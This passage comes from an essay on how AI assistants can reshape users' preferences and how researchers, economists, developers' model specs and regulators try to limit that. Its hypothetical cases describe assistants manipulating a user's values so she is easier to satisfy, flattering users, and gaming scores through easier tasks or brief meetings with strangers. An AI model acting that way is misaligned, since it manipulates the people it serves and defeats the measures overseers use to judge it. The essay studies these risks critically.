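An assistant could satisfy several of these conditions by changing the woman's values. If she feels torn between her career and her friend, she will feel less torn once she stops caring about the friend, so persuading her to stop would improve her inner coherence. Reflective endorsement has the same weakness as final reward, because Kanwal and Tran have the person judge by the values she ends up with. Epistemic integrity would forbid the assistant from falsely telling her that her friend has forgiven her or that most friendships fade. But the condition doesn't cover moral disagreement, and presumably it doesn't cover the claim that friendship matters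 less than people suppose either. Her options might also remain open, since she could still ring her friend.

The limit on influence is the one most likely to protect her. It compares her preferences with those she would have had under a reference policy, such as minimal intervention:

Δ(*t*) = distance at time *t* between her average preferences with the system and under the reference policy

sum of Δ(*t*) over all steps ≤ *B*, and Δ(*t*) ≤ δ at every step

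Here *B* limits total influence over the whole period, and δ limits how far she may be from the reference at any one time. The calculation doesn't include her later approval, so an assistant can't satisfy the limits by persuading her to approve.

The formula has some odd consequences. Suppose that we measure how much she cares about something from 0 to 1, once a week, and set *B* at 10. A lasting change of 0.1 uses up the budget in 100 weeks, and a change of 0.5 uses it up in 20. An assistant that helped her discover poetry would therefore eventually exceed its budget if she kept loving it. The formula also compares averages, so an assistant that was equally likely to make her care much more or much less about friendship would count as having no influence.

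Someone also has to choose the reference policy and the sizes of *B* and δ. Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing an educational system with a human tutor, and they concede that a baseline of no intervention works badly for someone already heading towards addiction or violence. They leave the measures and tolerances open and don't claim a complete solution. The limit could also miss the change if nobody recorded how much she cared about her friend at the start.

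### Aiming at flourishing directly

Limits on influence would frustrate people who want a system to help them change. To serve such people, Laukkonen and colleagues propose positive alignment, in which AI systems remain safe and also actively support human flourishing. The researchers, who come from universities and companies including Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, compare current AI safety work to a psychology that studies only illness. A model can avoid every harm on a list and still flatter its users. The researchers suggest that training a model towards good conduct might prevent such faults before anyone has to list them.

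One proposed safeguard is to have users and communities write their own goals, so that developers don't decide what flourishing is, and to have many centres of oversight instead of one. This proposal rests on a distinction between consented guidance, in which a person authorises a system to help her act on her higher-order goals, and imposition, in which someone else sets those goals for her. Consented guidance is much like a patient relying on a doctor's knowledge while keeping the final decision.

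Consent protects people best at the start, before the system has influenced them. The retired teacher in the earlier example agreed to every quest, yet the quests changed how he judged his book and his brother. If an assistant helps someone revise her goals and then asks her to authorise the new ones, her consent is partly a result of the assistant's influence. She could ask a friend to review the goals with her, or write down at the start which goals the assistant may not discuss. Both would make the guidance less convenient, and the second would also make it harder for her to change her mind.

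Positive alignment also lacks a clear test of success. Laukkonen and colleagues accept that people can agree more easily on what a model shouldn't do than on what flourishing is, and that tests for good outcomes are only beginning to appear. An objective that combines several goods may be harder to meet without benefiting the user than a satisfaction score. But the developer would still have to measure those goods, probably through reports that depend on the user's standards.

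### When satisfaction counts as evidence

Economists face a version of the same problem. A standard theorem says that, under certain conditions, nobody can rearrange the outcome of a competitive market to make one person better off without making another worse off. "Better off" means better by each person's own preferences, which the theorem takes as given. *Post-AGI Economies* (Perrier, 2026) points out that artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human abilities) could manipulate the preferences by which economists judge the outcome. On this view, a person benefits less from satisfying a preference that someone else induced than from satisfying one she formed herself.

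A hedonist would disagree if the two felt the same. Perrier restores the theorem by requiring that markets or institutions first deal with manipulation and other threats to autonomy. This condition makes the theorem's assumptions clear, but it doesn't give regulators a way to detect induced preferences.

Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, is more specific about evidence. If a system can change what people want, their purchases and their engagement don't show by themselves that it has benefited them. Ruan proposes that the more power a system has over preferences, the more we should require before we treat satisfied preferences as evidence of welfare:

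- People endorse the preference on reflection.
- They can challenge what the system does.
- They know about its influence.
- They can reverse the change.
- Measures of wellbeing that don't depend on their choices agree.

The first four conditions share a weakness with other tests that rely on the judgment of a person whose values have already changed. The woman in the quarrel might endorse her new indifference and not want to complain or reverse it, so these conditions would help her most if the assistant had to meet them early.

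Measures that don't depend on people's own reports are harder to influence by persuasion. An assistant that convinces a user she doesn't need friends still hasn't given her anyone to drive her home from hospital. Ruan would combine these reports with evidence about people's behaviour, health and institutions, and would compare the results with what would have happened without the system, where possible by having some people go without it. An optimiser scored on these measures would still search for easy ways to raise them, such as arranging many brief meetings with strangers if the score counted social contact.

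Ruan treats people's lasting capability to flourish as the ultimate goal, so satisfaction is only evidence of it. This standard protects people whose choices have shrunk, but it deals less well with changed tastes, because someone can lose the wish for friends and still have the opportunity to make them. Ruan partly addresses this by counting the ability to revise one's own ends as part of that capability.

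Under the theory, gains in one area also cannot make up for severe losses in another. No amount of entertainment would compensate for coercion or the loss of basic health, and freedom from manipulation is one of the minimum standards. A developer who accepted this would have to give up the single score that makes optimisation simple. Ruan's proposal is conceptual and leaves communities and institutions to decide where to set the minimum standards.

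### What developers say they aim for

Developers have made some of these choices in the documents that describe how their models should behave. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI announced a new version of its main document of this kind in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The document's five central values are now faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The list does not include maximising wellbeing or engagement. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that models should help users make their own decisions and pursue their own goals.

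An example in Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* closely resembles the case of Alice, who asked her assistant to refuse any later requests for fast food. A user has asked ChatGPT to stop him from ordering sweets on impulse, and later asks for a chocolate fondant. ChatGPT should ask him once whether he wants to make an exception, and place the order if he does. If he wants cupcakes for his child's class, ChatGPT should order them without asking.

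OpenAI's approach is to remind users of what they wanted earlier, then let them decide. That seems sensible when Alice is ordering a chocolate fondant. It would protect her less if her assistant had spent months soothing her worries about her health, because the assistant would have shaped the preferences behind her decision to confirm the order.

OpenAI also wants to avoid paternalism. According to Clubic, the company thinks a model goes wrong if it secretly decides what a person really wants or follows their words too literally. A model may help someone think before they send an angry email, but it mustn't treat its prediction of what they will want as a decision they have made.

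Other rules address flattery. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that users can ask for a particular point of view, but that the model shouldn't adopt one just to please them. In Clubic's example, users who have described themselves as committed Democrats should still get both sides' arguments about a Supreme Court decision unless they ask for a partisan account. When a model uses information about a user's priorities, for instance to compare job offers, it should state its assumptions so that the user can correct them.

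Anthropic addresses engagement more directly in the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026. Anthropic wants people to return to Claude only as they would to a friend who does them good, and it accepts their reliance on Claude if they would endorse it on reflection. This is another endorsement test, so its value depends on whether Claude has influenced their reflection.

These documents describe what the companies intend, not how the models behave or which measures the companies use to choose between versions. According to CNA, OpenAI admits that its models don't yet fully reflect the new document and says it is exploring training methods that might help.

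Outsiders can at least examine the text. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger thezvi compared the old and new versions line by line and found them similar in philosophy. He welcomed the guidance that a model should check with people when it expects they might not endorse a request on reflection. He mainly criticised the new examples, because many have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. Checking the models themselves requires trials like those the UK's AI Security Institute and others ran with GPT-4o. Those trials came before this version of the document, and most lasted a month or less.

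### What the law forbids

The European Union's AI Act has banned some forms of manipulation since February 2025. The ban covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the aim or effect of distorting people's behaviour, so a developer can break it without intending to. It applies if the technique appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes or is likely to cause significant harm.

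Like the 2021 draft, the ban requires harm, so it may not cover a woman who has happily given up her friends. It may also not apply if her assistant used only open argument.

The draft of China's 2026 rules on human-like AI services banned providers from adopting replacing social contact, controlling users psychologically or inducing dependence as design goals. A court applying this ban wouldn't need to decide whether a contented user was worse off. But a company that aims only at high satisfaction has none of these goals, even if its system learns that dependent users give higher ratings.

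### Supplying means instead of wellbeing

If every measure of wellbeing depends on something a system can change, developers could stop optimising wellbeing and instead build assistants that give people information and practical help, and let them decide how to use it. Such an assistant could tell the woman in the quarrel how others have repaired friendships, check the facts in her letter and book the train. Its developer would score it on whether the facts were right and the booking went through, and neither score would rise if she stopped caring about her friend.

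This approach also avoids choosing between theories of wellbeing, because a reliable timetable is useful to both hedonists and objective list theorists. It leaves people room to find out what matters to them by trying things and noticing how their lives go.

However, this approach gives up much useful help. Laukkonen and colleagues compare such a system to a doctor who only follows instructions. Someone who wants to drink less may need encouragement to do so on the evenings when he asks for the opposite. It is also hard to score the system without creating bad incentives. If the developer asks users whether the help was useful, approval becomes the objective again. If the developer counts completed tasks, the assistant may score higher by encouraging people to ask for easier tasks.

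The main reply is that a system which only supplies means still shapes preferences. Kanwal and Tran argue that nothing that structures people's interactions is neutral, because it makes some actions easier than others, and people come to want what they have learned to do. Even the wording of accurate information can affect what people prefer. In experiments by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, more people favoured a medical treatment when they read how many patients would survive than when they read how many would die, although the numbers were equivalent. Kanwal and Tran also cite research in which AI tools improved individuals' creative work but made it more alike. Asking someone what she wants can affect her answer too, so an assistant can't avoid the problem by asking more questions.

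Carroll and colleagues likewise think that most systems will affect people's preferences whether or not anyone intends it, and that ignoring the effect won't remove it. The assistants that Tomašev and colleagues model hold their users back even though they gain nothing from doing so.

The reply refutes the claim that such a system would be neutral. When a man who is trying to drink less asks what is open nearby, the assistant can describe the pub and the support group with equal accuracy, but it still has to list one first. The two approaches aren't equally risky, though. An assistant scored on train bookings may change what its user values as a side effect, but its score doesn't reward finding the change that would make her easiest to satisfy. Its developer would still have to look for such side effects and decide which to correct.
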